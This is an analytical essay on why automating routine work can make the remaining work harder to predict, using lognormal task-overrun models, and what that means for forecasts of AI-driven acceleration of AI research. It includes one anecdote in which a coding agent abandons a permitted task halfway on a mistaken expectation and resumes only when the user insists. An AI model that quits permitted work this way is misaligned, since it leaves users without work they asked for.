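# Why automating routine work can make the remaining work harder to predict, and what this means for forecasting AI research acceleration

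## Task estimates, overruns and AI research acceleration

Task estimation means predicting how long a piece of work will take. Managers use it to set deadlines, and AI forecasters do something similar when they estimate how many years AI research will need to reach a given level of capability. Automation complicates both because it removes some kinds of work from the schedule and leaves others.

Suppose a team that trains AI models spends about four weeks of each project on routine coding (scripts to load data, run tests and draw plots) and about one week working out why a training run went wrong. The manager can promise five weeks and usually come within a week of that. The team then hands the coding to AI agents, which finish it in a day. Projects now take a little over a week on average, but the manager finds deadlines harder to set. Troubleshooting can still take anywhere from a morning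 to a month, and because the predictable coding has shrunk from four weeks to a day, most of a project's length now depends on it.

Automation may be having the same effect on a larger scale in AI research, making the remaining work harder to predict as AI takes over the routine parts. The remaining work consists of tasks that people still do or that AI does with uncertain results. If nobody can say how long those tasks will take, nobody should be very sure how fast AI will improve. This suspicion could be wrong, because AI might also do the remaining tasks predictably, or those tasks might not determine the pace of research.

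### Why good estimates still add up to late projects

The blowup factor measures how far off an estimate was by dividing the actual time by the estimated time. A task estimated at one week that takes three has a blowup factor of 3. In *Why software projects take longer than you think* (2019), the software engineer Erik Bernhardsson used it to argue that developers may estimate decently but still finish projects late, partly for arithmetical reasons.

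Suppose a developer estimates that a task will take one week, and three outcomes are equally likely: half a week, one week and two weeks. The estimate is exactly right as a median, since as many outcomes fall below it as above. But the mean is 7/6 of a week, or about 1.17 weeks, because taking twice as long as planned adds a full week, while taking half as long saves only half a week.

The gap between the median and the mean matters more when a manager adds up several tasks. The mean of the total is the sum of the tasks' means, but the median of the total is generally not the sum of their medians. For example, two independent tasks of this kind, each with a median of 1 week, have nine equally likely totals. The median total is 2.5 weeks, not 2, while the mean total is 2.33 weeks, exactly twice the single-task mean of 7/6.

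Bernhardsson models the blowup factor with a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The curve is centered on log(1) = 0, so the median blowup factor is 1. Because doubling and halving are equal distances on a logarithmic scale, a task in this model is as likely to take more than twice its estimate as less than half. The standard deviation of the logarithm, σ (sigma), measures how far values typically lie from the center, and a higher σ means a task is less predictable. The mean blowup factor is e^(σ²/2), which rises with σ even though the median stays at 1.

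*σ-driven project management* (Bernhardsson, 2022) calculates that a task with σ = 1 has a 76% chance of finishing within twice its estimate and a 92% chance of finishing within four times. At σ = 1.4, those chances fall to 69% and 84%, but the chance of finishing in under half the estimate rises from 24% to 31%. A higher σ therefore makes large surprises more likely in both directions. These surprises raise the average completion time because an early finish can save at most the whole estimate, while a late one can overrun by any amount.

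Bernhardsson's 2019 table shows the effect of combining tasks with different σ in one schedule. Each task is estimated to take one week, and only one outcome in a hundred takes longer than the 99th percentile.

| Time in weeks | Task A (σ = 0.5) | Task B (σ = 1) | Task C (σ = 2) | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Mean | 1.13 | 1.65 | 7.39 | 10.18 |
| 99th percentile | 3.20 | 10.24 | 104.87 | 107.99 |

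A manager who adds the estimates promises three weeks, but the median total is four weeks and the mean is just over ten, which matches the sum of the three tasks' means to within a hundredth. One time in a hundred, the job takes more than 108 weeks, or over two years. Task C accounts for nearly three-quarters of the mean and almost all of the 99th percentile. If all three tasks had σ = 1, the mean total would be 4.95 weeks and the 99th percentile 18.85. So a planner learns more from finding the most uncertain task, as Bernhardsson recommends, than from refining the other two estimates.

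Task C also illustrates a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are common enough to dominate the total. A lognormal distribution behaves this way at σ = 2 but hardly does at σ = 0.5. In Bernhardsson's longer list of seven one-week tasks, only one has σ = 2, and it accounts for 7.39 of the 15.71 weeks in the mean total.

These calculations come from a model and rely on some generous assumptions. The model assumes that people estimate the median correctly, and the table treats tasks as independent, though in practice whatever delays one task often delays related ones. The means would still add if delays were correlated, but bad outcomes would tend to occur together. In data from real projects, one developer's records in the essay *Task estimation* closely fit a lognormal with σ = 1, while Bernhardsson's fit to a public dataset has a tail so heavy that the mean blowup factor is infinite.

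### What "less predictable" can mean

The manager's complaint about the deadline could mean several different things, and confusing them leads to mistaken arguments about automation.

Relative spread, or the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Absolute spread is the standard deviation itself, in hours, days or years. Automation can reduce absolute spread while increasing relative spread. Say the team's routine coding took 20 working days on average with a standard deviation of 2, and the troubleshooting took 5 days on average with a standard deviation of 5. Assuming the tasks are independent, the squares of their standard deviations add, so the whole project had a mean of 25 days and a standard deviation of √(4 + 25), or about 5.4 days, for a relative spread of 22%. If the agents then cut the coding to one day with almost no variation, the mean drops to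 6 days and the standard deviation to about 5.0, but the relative spread rises to 83%.

The project has become almost four times less predictable relative to its length, but slightly more predictable in days. Both descriptions are correct, and which one matters depends on the use. A customer waiting for delivery cares about days. A forecast that a milestone is two years away, give or take a factor of three, is a relative claim, and it implies a range of eight months to six years. If AI shortens the central estimate to six months and the factor of three stays the same, the range shrinks to between two and eighteen months.

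σ measures only the relative kind. In the lognormal model the relative spread is √(e^(σ²) − 1), whatever the size of the task: about 0.53 at σ = 0.5, 1.3 at σ = 1 and 7.3 at σ = 2. A one-hour task with σ = 2 therefore has a standard deviation of some 54 hours, while a 1,000-hour task with σ = 0.5 has one of about 600. The short task is far less predictable by σ and does far less damage to a calendar.

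A team may also have no record of similar past tasks to estimate from, a problem that neither spread captures. Joel on Software's *Evidence Based Scheduling* (2007) advises managers to split a schedule into tasks of at most 16 hours, partly because developers can estimate small jobs, such as writing a subroutine or parsing a file, from having done them before. Without that history, nobody knows σ or whether the median is anywhere near the estimate. A team that has run the same kind of experiment two hundred times may know that durations vary fivefold and plan around it, but a team trying to get an untested training method to work can't tell beforehand whether the variation is fivefold or fiftyfold.

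### How AI speeds up AI research

AI researchers come up with ideas, write code to try them, run experiments and analyze what comes back. Thomas Kwa (2026), of METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assumes that coding took about half of a researcher's time before AI tools arrived. Thinking, writing, experiments and communication took the rest. (The half is roughly the median answer among people Kwa has asked, so it is soft.)

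AI has helped most visibly with coding, but a jump in code does not imply an equal jump in progress. Labor uplift is how many times faster researchers get work done because they use AI. The pace of progress is how fast AI capabilities improve overall, compared with a past period. Research also depends on compute, the processing power used for experiments and training, and faster researchers do not make the chips any faster.

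Kwa's figures imply that an eightfold increase in code output less than doubles the speed of research and development. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding is half of research and AI does nothing for the other half, a standard economic formula gives a labor uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83. Kwa lowers this to about 2.5 because some of the new code is probably wordier or less useful than the old. To convert labor uplift into overall research and development speed, Kwa borrows a rough rule that raises it to the power 0.55, with the remaining weight on compute. Under that rule, a labor uplift of 2.83 speeds up research and development by a factor of 1.77.

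Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the labor uplift needed to double the pace of AI progress. Capabilities grow through better algorithms and more training compute, so if algorithms alone are to double the overall pace, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter about equally, the labor uplift has to be the square of the algorithmic speedup, or roughly four to nine. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so sustaining the faster pace for months requires still more uplift. Cotra estimates an uplift of around 10, with wide uncertainty in both directions.

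Under Kwa's rule, an uplift of only about 3.5 is enough for a doubling. Much of the difference from Cotra's figure arises because Kwa considers doubling the speed of research and development at one moment, while Cotra considers doubling the growth of capabilities over many months, with training compute still growing at its usual rate. Anyone who quotes an "AI speedup" without saying which quantity it refers to could be off by a factor of three or more.

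The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of when AI will automate AI research and what happens afterwards, defines two milestones that help to mark how much of the work AI has taken over. One is the Automated Coder (AC), which a lab has when AI coders, running on 5% of its compute, keep the project moving as fast as human coders without AI would. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes this more plainly as the point at which a lab would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was speeding up coding by about 2x, and guessed that an AC would correspond to about 20x.

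A lab has a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best humans without AI. A SAR differs from an AC mainly in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and interpreting their results. It must match a staff in which every researcher is as good as the lab's best. Human researchers would no longer do anything better than the AI, but this would not necessarily eliminate the remaining work. An AI could choose experiments better than any human and still be unable to predict with much accuracy when the next one will produce a useful result.

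Takeoff is the period in which AI that does AI research speeds up AI progress, possibly very quickly. Its speed depends heavily on the returns to software R&D, written r, which is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software efficiency is how much capability a lab gets from a given amount of compute. Once AI does all the research, each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the last if r is above 1, even with no new chips, and more time if r is below 1.

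*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports a METR estimate that by November 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a SAR in 2027 unless developers slow down on purpose. But in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), AI agents tried to discover a new training technique on their own, and the best attempts achieved 15% of the gain that human researchers had got from a technique they had discovered.

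## The case that automation leaves less predictable work

Software developers blamed automation for their missed deadlines well before AI agents could take over a programming task. Compilers, code libraries and scripts had already been automating their routine work for decades.

In the 2022 essay on σ, Bernhardsson suggests a reason. If a developer can predict how long work will take, it is probably repetitive, and developers get rid of repetitive work by writing it once as a shared tool. Suppose an engineer needs a day to build one API integration (code that lets one program exchange data with another). A hundred integrations will take fewer than a hundred days, because by the third day or so the engineer will start building a framework to produce them faster. Total effort falls a lot but total uncertainty falls a bit less, so σ goes up. This happens between companies too, since the engineer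 may publish the framework or start a business that sells integrations as a service. Bernhardsson offers this as a theory, without data, and uses it to explain why software teams should abandon many of their projects.

Carly N., then a director of application architecture at the education company Cengage, had made much the same argument in *Estimation Accuracy in Software Engineering* (2018). Road builders repeat the same steps on every project, so their managers know how long it takes to grade a roadbed or pour concrete, and even how long a granite outcrop will delay them. A software developer who notices that a task reliably takes four hours writes a script that does it in two minutes. Eventually only new and open-ended tasks are left, and nobody has enough history to estimate those. Yet Carly N. also argues that delivery dates become more certain as a team automates more. The two claims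 are compatible if the first is about the relative spread of completion times and the second is about the absolute spread. Absolute spread falls because a task that shrinks from four hours to two minutes can no longer cause a delay of hours.

*The New Methodology* (Fowler, 2005) makes an older and stronger version of this argument. Fowler estimates that design is about 10% of the job in bridge building. The rest is construction, which builders can schedule because the drawings tell them what to do. In software, Fowler follows the programmer Jack Reeves in treating source code as part of the design. Construction is then only the compiler's work of turning code into a working program, which costs almost nothing. All the paid work is design, which Fowler doubts anyone can plan reliably. Fowler allows for exceptions, such as NASA's space shuttle software group, which worked predictably with a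 large team, plenty of time and stable requirements, but most businesses won't pay for those conditions.

Outside software, the usual source is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers who think human operators are unreliable automate whatever they can, and leave the operators "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". The operators can end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks that were not chosen to suit people. Bainbridge was worried about skill and safety, not deadlines. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) draws a conclusion from the paper that is closer to scheduling, that fully automating complex tasks may give people spikes and troughs of work instead of a steady load.

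### Four mechanisms

Automation could make the remaining work less predictable by changing the mix of tasks, by reducing the number of tasks to average over, by leaving estimators with less data, or by leaving harder cases within each type of task. Each can happen without the others, and evidence for one is not evidence for the rest.

When tools shorten the tasks with a low σ but not those with a high σ, the high-σ tasks take up a larger share of the schedule, as troubleshooting did for the manager who handed four weeks of coding to AI agents. This happens even though no single task becomes less predictable.

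Averaging depends on the number of tasks. When delays are independent, some tasks finish early while others run late, and for similar tasks the relative spread of the total shrinks with the square root of their number. Suppose each of Bernhardsson's hundred integrations has a median of one day and σ = 0.5. Building them by hand takes 113 days on average with a standard deviation of 6 days, a relative spread of 5%. Now suppose the engineer builds a framework instead, with a median of ten days and the same σ of 0.5, after which the integrations take no time at all. The mean drops to 11.3 days but the standard deviation is still 6 days, so the relative spread is 53%. The framework has the same σ as a single integration, but it is only one task, and nothing offsets its delays. (If a slow security review had been holding up all hundred integrations together, there would have been little averaging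 to lose.)

Repetitive work also supplies the records people use to make estimates, including records of the small tasks that Joel on Software recommends. Formal estimation methods also depend on human work. *ACEM* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate the cost of software built with AI agents, reviews the standard techniques. Function points measure how much functionality human developers must implement, and story points record a team's shared judgment of each task's difficulty. Neither was designed for projects in which AI agents write much of the code while people plan, prompt and review.

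Missing data makes forecasts worse even if the work is as regular as ever. Suppose a task has σ = 0.5, but the manager is unsure of its median, with a factor of two in either direction counting as one standard deviation. This adds an uncertainty of ln 2, or 0.69, on the logarithmic scale. The manager's effective σ becomes √(0.5² + 0.69²), or about 0.85, and the relative spread rises from 0.53 to 1.04. A wrong median affects every task of that kind, so the errors do not cancel out over many tasks, but the manager can correct it after timing a few of them. Lost data should therefore matter most just after a team changes how it works, and it will keep mattering if every new AI model changes the work again.

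Automation can leave people with a larger share of hard cases even if their task keeps the same name. The 2025 paper *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* describes a chatbot that acts as a gatekeeper, handling some requests and diverting the rest to human agents, for example because a request is hard to categorize or the company has not authorized the chatbot to deal with it. The agents still answer customers, but they see fewer of the simple requests.

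Something similar seems to have happened on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. According to *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026), basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before the release of generative AI to about 7% three years after it, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. A machine assessment of difficulty found a similar shift. These are shares, so the number of hard questions may not have risen, and a hard question does not necessarily take an unpredictable time to answer. But the figures fit the idea that people now take their easy questions to AI and ask each other the hard ones.

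Automating the easy cases may also make the hard ones harder to deal with. Bainbridge pointed out that operators learn how a plant behaves by running it. Some would arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who only watches an automatic system gets less of this practice, but still has to take over when something unusual goes wrong. The Second Thoughts blog post *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* describes the same problem in programming. A programmer who finishes a small part of a project understands the whole slightly better, but an AI agent that discards its memory after the task does not pass that understanding on.

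### An example with eleven tasks

Changing the mix of tasks can have a large effect by itself. A project might have ten routine tasks, each with a median of 1 day and σ = 0.3, and one novel task with a median of 5 days and σ = 1.2. The team does the tasks one after another, delays are independent, and the manager knows all these numbers.

By the lognormal formulas, a routine task has a mean of 1.046 days and a standard deviation of 0.321 days. Ten of them together have a mean of 10.46 days and a standard deviation of 0.321 × √10, or 1.02 days. The novel task has a mean of 5 × e^0.72, or 10.27 days, and a standard deviation of 18.43 days. The whole project has a mean of 20.7 days and a standard deviation of √(1.02² + 18.43²), or 18.5 days, which gives a relative spread of 0.89.

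AI then makes the routine tasks ten times faster without changing their σ. Their combined mean falls to 1.05 days and their standard deviation to 0.10 days, while the novel task stays exactly as it was. The project's mean drops to 11.3 days, but its standard deviation is still 18.4 days, so the relative spread rises to 1.63. (The project as a whole is only 1.8 times faster, an instance of Amdahl's law, by which the part of a job that nobody speeds up limits the overall gain.)

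Absolute spread barely changes because the novel task accounted for 99.7% of the variance even before automation. But automation raises that task's share of the mean from 50% to 91%. Since the routine tasks add almost no variance, the project's relative spread is very close to the novel task's own relative spread, 1.79, multiplied by that share. The project's relative spread therefore cannot exceed 1.79, however fast the routine work becomes.

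Before the change, a manager who promises the median would say about 16 days, and one project in ten would take more than 34 days, about twice the promise. After the change, the manager would say about 6 days, and one project in ten would take more than 24 days, which is shorter than before but four times the promise.

The σ values in the example are invented, but some evidence supports a gap like this between routine and novel work. Marshall and Meckling (1962), in *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development*, compared early and late estimates of the production cost of 22 military aircraft and missiles. Technical experts sorted the programs by the size of the technical advance each attempted, and two analysts separately adjusted the costs for inflation and the number of units built. The standard deviation of the logarithm of the resulting cost ratios comes to 0.2 to 0.4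 for small advances, 0.4 to 0.6 for medium ones and 0.9 to 1.0 for large ones. Three of the ten programs attempting large advances had unusually late first estimates, and excluding them lowers that group's figure to about 0.8.

Those figures are for cost, and development times were much less erratic. For ten of the systems, Marshall and Meckling give the ratio of actual to predicted time until the equipment was operational. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.5, which implies a σ of only about 0.25. One novel task could well have a higher σ than a whole weapons program, in which errors on many separate tasks can average out, but 1.2 is probably toward the high end. If the novel task had σ = 0.8, speeding up the routine tasks would still raise the relative spread from 0.38 to 0.82.

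### A tail that was already there

In this example, automation makes an existing risk of long delays more visible. The chance that the project takes more than 60 days falls from 2.8% to 2.0%, and the chance that it takes more than 200 days falls from 0.12% to 0.11%. Faster routine work saves about nine days, which shortens a typical project considerably but makes little difference to one that lasts hundreds of days.

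A theorem about lognormal sums explains why. *Asymptotics of sums of lognormal random variables with Gaussian copula* (Asmussen and Rojas-Nandayapa, 2008) shows that when one term has a higher σ than all the others, the chance that the sum exceeds a threshold approaches the chance that this term exceeds it by itself as the threshold rises. In the example, that term is the novel task, and AI has changed neither its median nor its σ, so the project has the same tail before and after automation.

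The other tasks have little effect on the chance of a very long total because their tails thin much faster. On the logarithmic scale, a novel task that takes 60 days is ln(60/5)/1.2, or 2.1, standard deviations above its median. A routine task that took 60 days would be ln(60)/0.3, or 13.6, standard deviations above its median, which for practical purposes never happens. Gulisashvili and Tankov (2013) note in *Tail behavior of sums and differences of log-normal random variables* that the leading term in the probability that a sum exceeds a high threshold x is exp(−(ln x)²/(2σ²)), where σ is the largest of any task. A routine task with a low σ could have a much longer median than the novel task and would still stop mattering once x was high enough.

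When task times are independent and heavy-tailed, a very large overrun almost always comes from one task going badly wrong rather than from a run of moderate delays. Probabilists call this the principle of the single big jump. Foss and Richards (2008), in *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables*, examine how dependent the tasks can be while the principle still holds. It clearly fails if two tasks always take exactly the same time, because then neither is ever late alone.

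The lognormal theorem still holds when delays are correlated, provided the logarithms of the durations jointly follow a normal distribution and no task's duration is fully determined by the others. But if one misunderstanding about the requirements stretched all eleven tasks by the same factor, no single task would be responsible for the overrun, and making the routine tasks faster would shorten even the worst overruns.

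### When the argument fails

The result depends on which tasks AI speeds up. The table below applies different speedups to the same eleven tasks, leaving every σ unchanged.

| What AI speeds up | Mean (days) | Absolute spread (days) | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.7 | 18.5 | 0.89 |
| Routine tasks 10x | 11.3 | 18.4 | 1.63 |
| Routine tasks 10x, novel task 5x | 3.1 | 3.7 | 1.19 |
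| All tasks 10x | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.89 |
| Novel task 10x | 11.5 | 2.1 | 0.18 |

If AI speeds up every task equally, the relative spread stays the same and the absolute spread shrinks in proportion to the schedule. The relative spread rises only when AI speeds up the routine tasks more than the novel one. Even then, the team may be much better off. If routine work becomes ten times faster and novel work five times faster, the project becomes less predictable relative to its length, but its standard deviation falls from two and a half weeks to under four days.

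AI does sometimes shorten the tasks that people find hardest, rather than simply leaving them for people to do. *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) compared developers using a copilot, which suggests code as they work, with developers using an agent, which carries out more of the task itself. Participants completed 25% of tasks correctly with copilots and 60% with agents. Nobody finished either of the two data analysis problems with a copilot in the time allowed, but some participants did with an agent. Among those who got a task right, the average time they spent working on it themselves fell from 25.1 minutes with copilots to 12.5 with agents. The study's measure of user effort doesn't show the total time until a task was done, and tasks that fit into an experimental session are very different from open-ended research.

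The argument also assumes that predictable work disappears, as Bernhardsson's theory implies it should, but some predictable work cannot be factored out. Suppose the project also includes a training run that occupies the team's chips for exactly ten days, and the other tasks can't start until it ends. Making the routine tasks ten times faster then raises the relative spread from 0.60 to 0.86. Without the training run, it rises from 0.89 to 1.63. The fixed ten days lengthen the project without adding uncertainty, so the spread is smaller relative to the total.

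Finally, the routine tasks may be the less predictable ones. Every software project needs testing and debugging, but Fowler calls them "impossible to schedule", since nobody knows in advance how many faults there are or how deep they go. If AI takes over debugging, it removes a source of uncertainty. If the example's σ values are reversed, so that the ten routine tasks have σ = 1.2 and the novel task has σ = 0.3, with the same medians, the project has a mean of 25.8 days and a relative spread of 0.46. Making the routine tasks ten times faster then cuts the mean to 7.3 days, the relative spread to 0.27, and the absolute spread from 11.8 days to 2.0.

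## The case that AI keeps the work predictable

The eleven-task example may be too pessimistic in holding the novel task's σ at 1.2 no matter how much AI sped up the work. A figure like 1.2 suits a team that promises a date before trying anything, picks one approach and stays with it until it succeeds. Cheap AI labor lets a team try the work before promising a date, run several attempts in parallel and drop the ones that stall, which should make very long delays rarer. A lab also runs many projects at once, so its total output can be much steadier than that of any single project.

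### Trying the work before estimating it

Developers have usually estimated a task from its description, because trying it out took almost as much work as doing it. In *Writing code is cheap now*, the programmer Willison traces many planning habits to how long code took to write. A few hundred lines of clean, tested code used to take most developers a day or more, so teams spent a long time designing and estimating before they wrote any. Willison now recommends starting an AI agent on an idea even when it doesn't seem worth the time, since the worst result is some wasted tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for).

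In *Code research projects with async coding agents like Claude Code and Codex*, Willison (2025) describes, for example, asking an agent to run a text-formatting library, partly written in C, inside Pyodide, a version of Python for web browsers. The agent gave up halfway because it expected the compiler to take too long. When Willison insisted, it continued and found that the library relied on a component that Pyodide lacks. Willison asked whether it could rewrite the library without that component, and it did. A developer who had promised a completion date based only on the task description would have run into both obstacles after making the promise.

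Other programmers use agents in the same way. Willison (2025), in *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, passes on the engineer Josh Bleecher Snyder's tip to "send out a scout", which means giving an agent a hard task in a large codebase to see where it gets stuck, with no intention of keeping its code. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, studied the writings of four well-known early adopters and found that these developers had agents quickly prototype several approaches, then chose the most promising. *What should we do when code is cheap?* (2026) recommends writing code early because doing so reveals decisions that the written specification missed. None of these sources measures whether anyone's estimates improved.

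Suppose a day of prototyping removes half of the novel task's σ². The remaining σ is √(1.44/2), or 0.85, and the relative spread falls from 1.79 to 1.03. To be 95% sure of meeting a deadline, a manager would have to allow 7.2 times the median time without the prototype, but 4.0 times the new median with it.

A manager who can wait a day before naming a date can use a prototype to learn how hard a task is, although the prototype does not make the task any easier. Someone who has to forecast the project a year ahead, before anyone has built a prototype, still faces the full σ of 1.2. Most forecasts of AI research are of this kind, so quick prototypes should help labs plan their next month more than they help outsiders predict the next three years.

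Prototypes can also give a wrong idea of how hard a project will be. Willison notes that an agent can often show within minutes that something is possible, but its failure doesn't prove the opposite. The Pyodide project would have looked hopeless to anyone who stopped at the agent's first report. *What should we do when code is cheap?* lists performance, security, resilience and overall architecture among the difficulties developers reach after speeding through the easy parts. A rough version that works on one laptop provides little information about any of these.

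### Running several attempts at once

The idea of hedging a difficult project with parallel attempts is much older than AI agents. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, worked out when the US Air Force should pay for competing designs of the same system. The case for paying is clearest when the technical advance is large, when nobody knows which design will be best, and when prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. AI agents have made the last condition much easier to meet in software.

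One attempt at the novel task, with its median of 5 days and σ of 1.2, has a 95th percentile of about 36 days. Suppose instead that four agents start at the same time, their durations are independent, and the team needs only one of them to succeed. The task takes longer than a given time only if all four attempts do, so the chance of that is the fourth power of the chance for one attempt. A single attempt has a 47% chance of taking more than 5.4 days, so the chance that all four do is 0.47⁴, or about 5%. The fastest of the four therefore has a median of about 1.5 days and a 95th percentile of about 5.4 days, which is close to the median of a single attempt.

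With four agents, the standard deviation falls from 18.4 days to 1.8, and the relative spread halves, from 1.79 to 0.90. If the team stops the other three agents as soon as one succeeds, it uses about 8 agent-days in total on average, compared with 10.3 for a single attempt. Rare, very long runs account for most of a single attempt's average time, and the team almost never has to wait for one to finish.

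This result depends on independence. Some of what makes a task slow belongs to the task itself: the data may be corrupt, or the method may simply not work. Every attempt suffers from that. The rest belongs to the particular attempt, such as a bad choice of library or a bug that one agent introduced and another did not. The duration of attempt i can then be written as

5 × e^(S + Eᵢ) days,

where S is the same for all attempts and each Eᵢ is separate. Their variances add up to σ², or 1.44. The fastest attempt takes 5 × e^S × e^(smallest Eᵢ) days. More attempts make the smallest Eᵢ smaller, but they leave S alone.

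| Share of σ² common to all four attempts | Median of the fastest (days) | 95th percentile (days) | Average agent-days used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5 | 5.4 | 8 |
| 25% | 1.7 | 7.8 | 11 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 11.3 | 14 |
| 75% | 2.7 | 17.0 | 20 |
| 100% | 5.0 | 36.0 | 41 |

When attempts share 50% of their variance, running them in parallel still cuts the 95th percentile by two-thirds, but it now uses more resources than a single attempt. It also improves predictability less than speed. The 95th percentile is 5.4 times the median, compared with 7.2 times for one attempt, and adding agents can't bring the ratio below about 4 because the shared part alone has a σ of 0.85.

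Repeated attempts by language models on mathematics problems give some idea of the real share. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analyzes records in which two Llama models tried each problem 10,000 times. For a problem picked at random, the correlation between the success of one attempt and the success of another was between 0.41 and 0.61, because both attempts faced the same problem. In a separate set of records, the correlation that remained once the problem was fixed was close to zero. These results match the model above, in which attempts differ independently once S is set, and point to the middle rows of the table. They are a rough guide at best, because the records cover older models and problems with known answers, and show success or failure instead of time taken. Also, a team that deliberately tries four different approaches might find that its attempts have less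 in common than 10,000 repetitions of one prompt.

The long tail also returns when problems differ in difficulty. An AI that solves a problem one time in ten will almost certainly solve it within 100 independent attempts, because its chance of failing every time is about 3 in 100,000. If it solves another problem only once in 10,000 attempts, it has a 99% chance of failing all 100. Someone who doesn't know which kind of problem they have should therefore expect the chance of failure to fall quickly at first and then very slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that, averaged over many problems, failure declines as a power of the number of attempts exactly when the distribution of success rates follows a power law near zero. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) measured an exponent of 0.34 for a small Llama model on 164 programming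 problems. At that rate, halving the share of unsolved problems takes nearly eight times as many attempts.

### Knowing which attempt worked

The arithmetic of the fastest attempt applies only if the team can tell when an attempt has succeeded. Bay and Yearick examined a case in which nobody could check the answers directly. A small model answered each of 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times. At least one answer was right for 88% of the problems, but the most common answer, which systems without a checker often return, was right for only 45%. The 45% figure hardly changed after about 64 attempts per problem.

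A person often has to check the code that AI writes. Willison was at first skeptical of running several agents at once because reviewing their output was already the bottleneck. He could still review and accept only one significant change at a time. If each of four attempts needs a day of expert review before anyone knows whether it worked, those four days may cancel out much of the time the agents saved. The problem is worse in research, where finding out whether an idea works may be the whole task.

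AI does very well when its work is easy to check. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes how this works in software engineering (SWE). The AI first writes a set of tests, then repeatedly changes its code and reruns them. It still makes mistakes and poor decisions, but the tests expose most of them, so a mistake tends to add one more round of work instead of making the project fail. In two large software projects, AI working this way did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work. This shortens the tail in a different way from running attempts in parallel, because a single attempt can now recover from its own errors.

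Redwood Research expected that by the end of 2026 AI would have an even chance of completing easily checked software tasks that take people years or decades, as long as the tasks don't need many new ideas. For 90% reliability, it expected the limit to be closer to hours or days. AI would then usually finish an enormous range of tasks, but not reliably enough for a manager to schedule them safely. Redwood does not conclude that such work has become predictable. On a hard AI research task that involved improving something already well optimized, the AI made about as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. It was poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue.

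### Restarting and giving up

A team that cannot afford four attempts at once can make them one after another. Computer scientists often do this with search programs that make random choices. If a run has not finished by some cutoff, they stop it and restart with different random choices. *Algorithm Portfolio Design* (2013) found that, on hard search problems, a portfolio of runs outperformed the best single method, and that restarting one good method was often the best strategy.

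*Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts* (Lorenz, 2017) proves that for any task with a lognormal duration, restarting at some cutoff reduces the average time. The gain is marginal up to a σ of about 0.8 and then grows quickly. By Lorenz's formula, the best cutoff at σ = 0.8 saves less than 2% of the average. At σ = 1.2, restarting the novel task every 4.7 days cuts its average from 10.3 days to 7.4 and its 95th percentile from 36 days to about 22. *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms* (2022) extends the result to practically every long-tailed distribution in common use. With such a distribution, a long wait suggests that the run is one of the very long ones and that a new run would probably finish sooner.

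Restarts have the same limit as parallel attempts, since they change the approach but not the task. *Counting-Based Search* (2014) tested several search methods with and without restarts. Restarts generally prevent very long runs, but on the Market Split Problem they made every method it tested worse. One likely reason is that the problem itself is hard, so restarting only discards work already done.

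A team can also abandon a project and move to a new one. Bernhardsson calculates when it should do so, using a simple model in which all projects are worth the same, a team learns nothing about a project's progress until the project suddenly finishes, and another project of the same kind is always available. In this model, the team should switch when its current project becomes less likely to succeed per day of further work than a new one.

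| σ | Projects finished | When to give up (multiple of the estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100% | 14.92 |
| 0.8 | 99% | 6.74 |
| 1.0 | 88% | 3.20 |
| 1.2 | 64% | 1.53 |
| 1.4 | 41% | 0.72 |

The rule changes quickly with σ. At σ = 1.0, a team should give up on a project estimated at one week after a little over three weeks, and it will finish 88% of what it starts. At σ = 1.4, it should give up after about five days, before the estimated time has run out, and it will finish only 41%. In the model, this early cutoff reduces the average work per finished project to about 1.4 weeks, including time spent on abandoned projects, compared with 2.7 weeks if the team never gave up.

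The rule can also make the team's records misleading. At σ = 1.4, every project the team finishes comes in under its estimate, because the team has dropped all the others. Anyone who looked only at finished projects would conclude that the team was very good at meeting deadlines. Records that leave out abandoned work will therefore understate σ, possibly by a lot.

Bernhardsson's assumption that a team learns nothing during a project is too strict in practice, and easily built prototypes make it less realistic still. A team can stop earlier if it sees the project going badly, or continue past the cutoff if it sees that the project is nearly done. The assumption that another project is always available matters more. A company choosing between features can usually drop one and build another, but a company that must fix a security hole before shipping its product has no substitute project. At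 σ = 1.4, it would reach the cutoff with the hole still open 59% of the time. If it then carried on, the cutoff rule would not have helped. It could instead try a different approach, but that would help only as much as a restart would.

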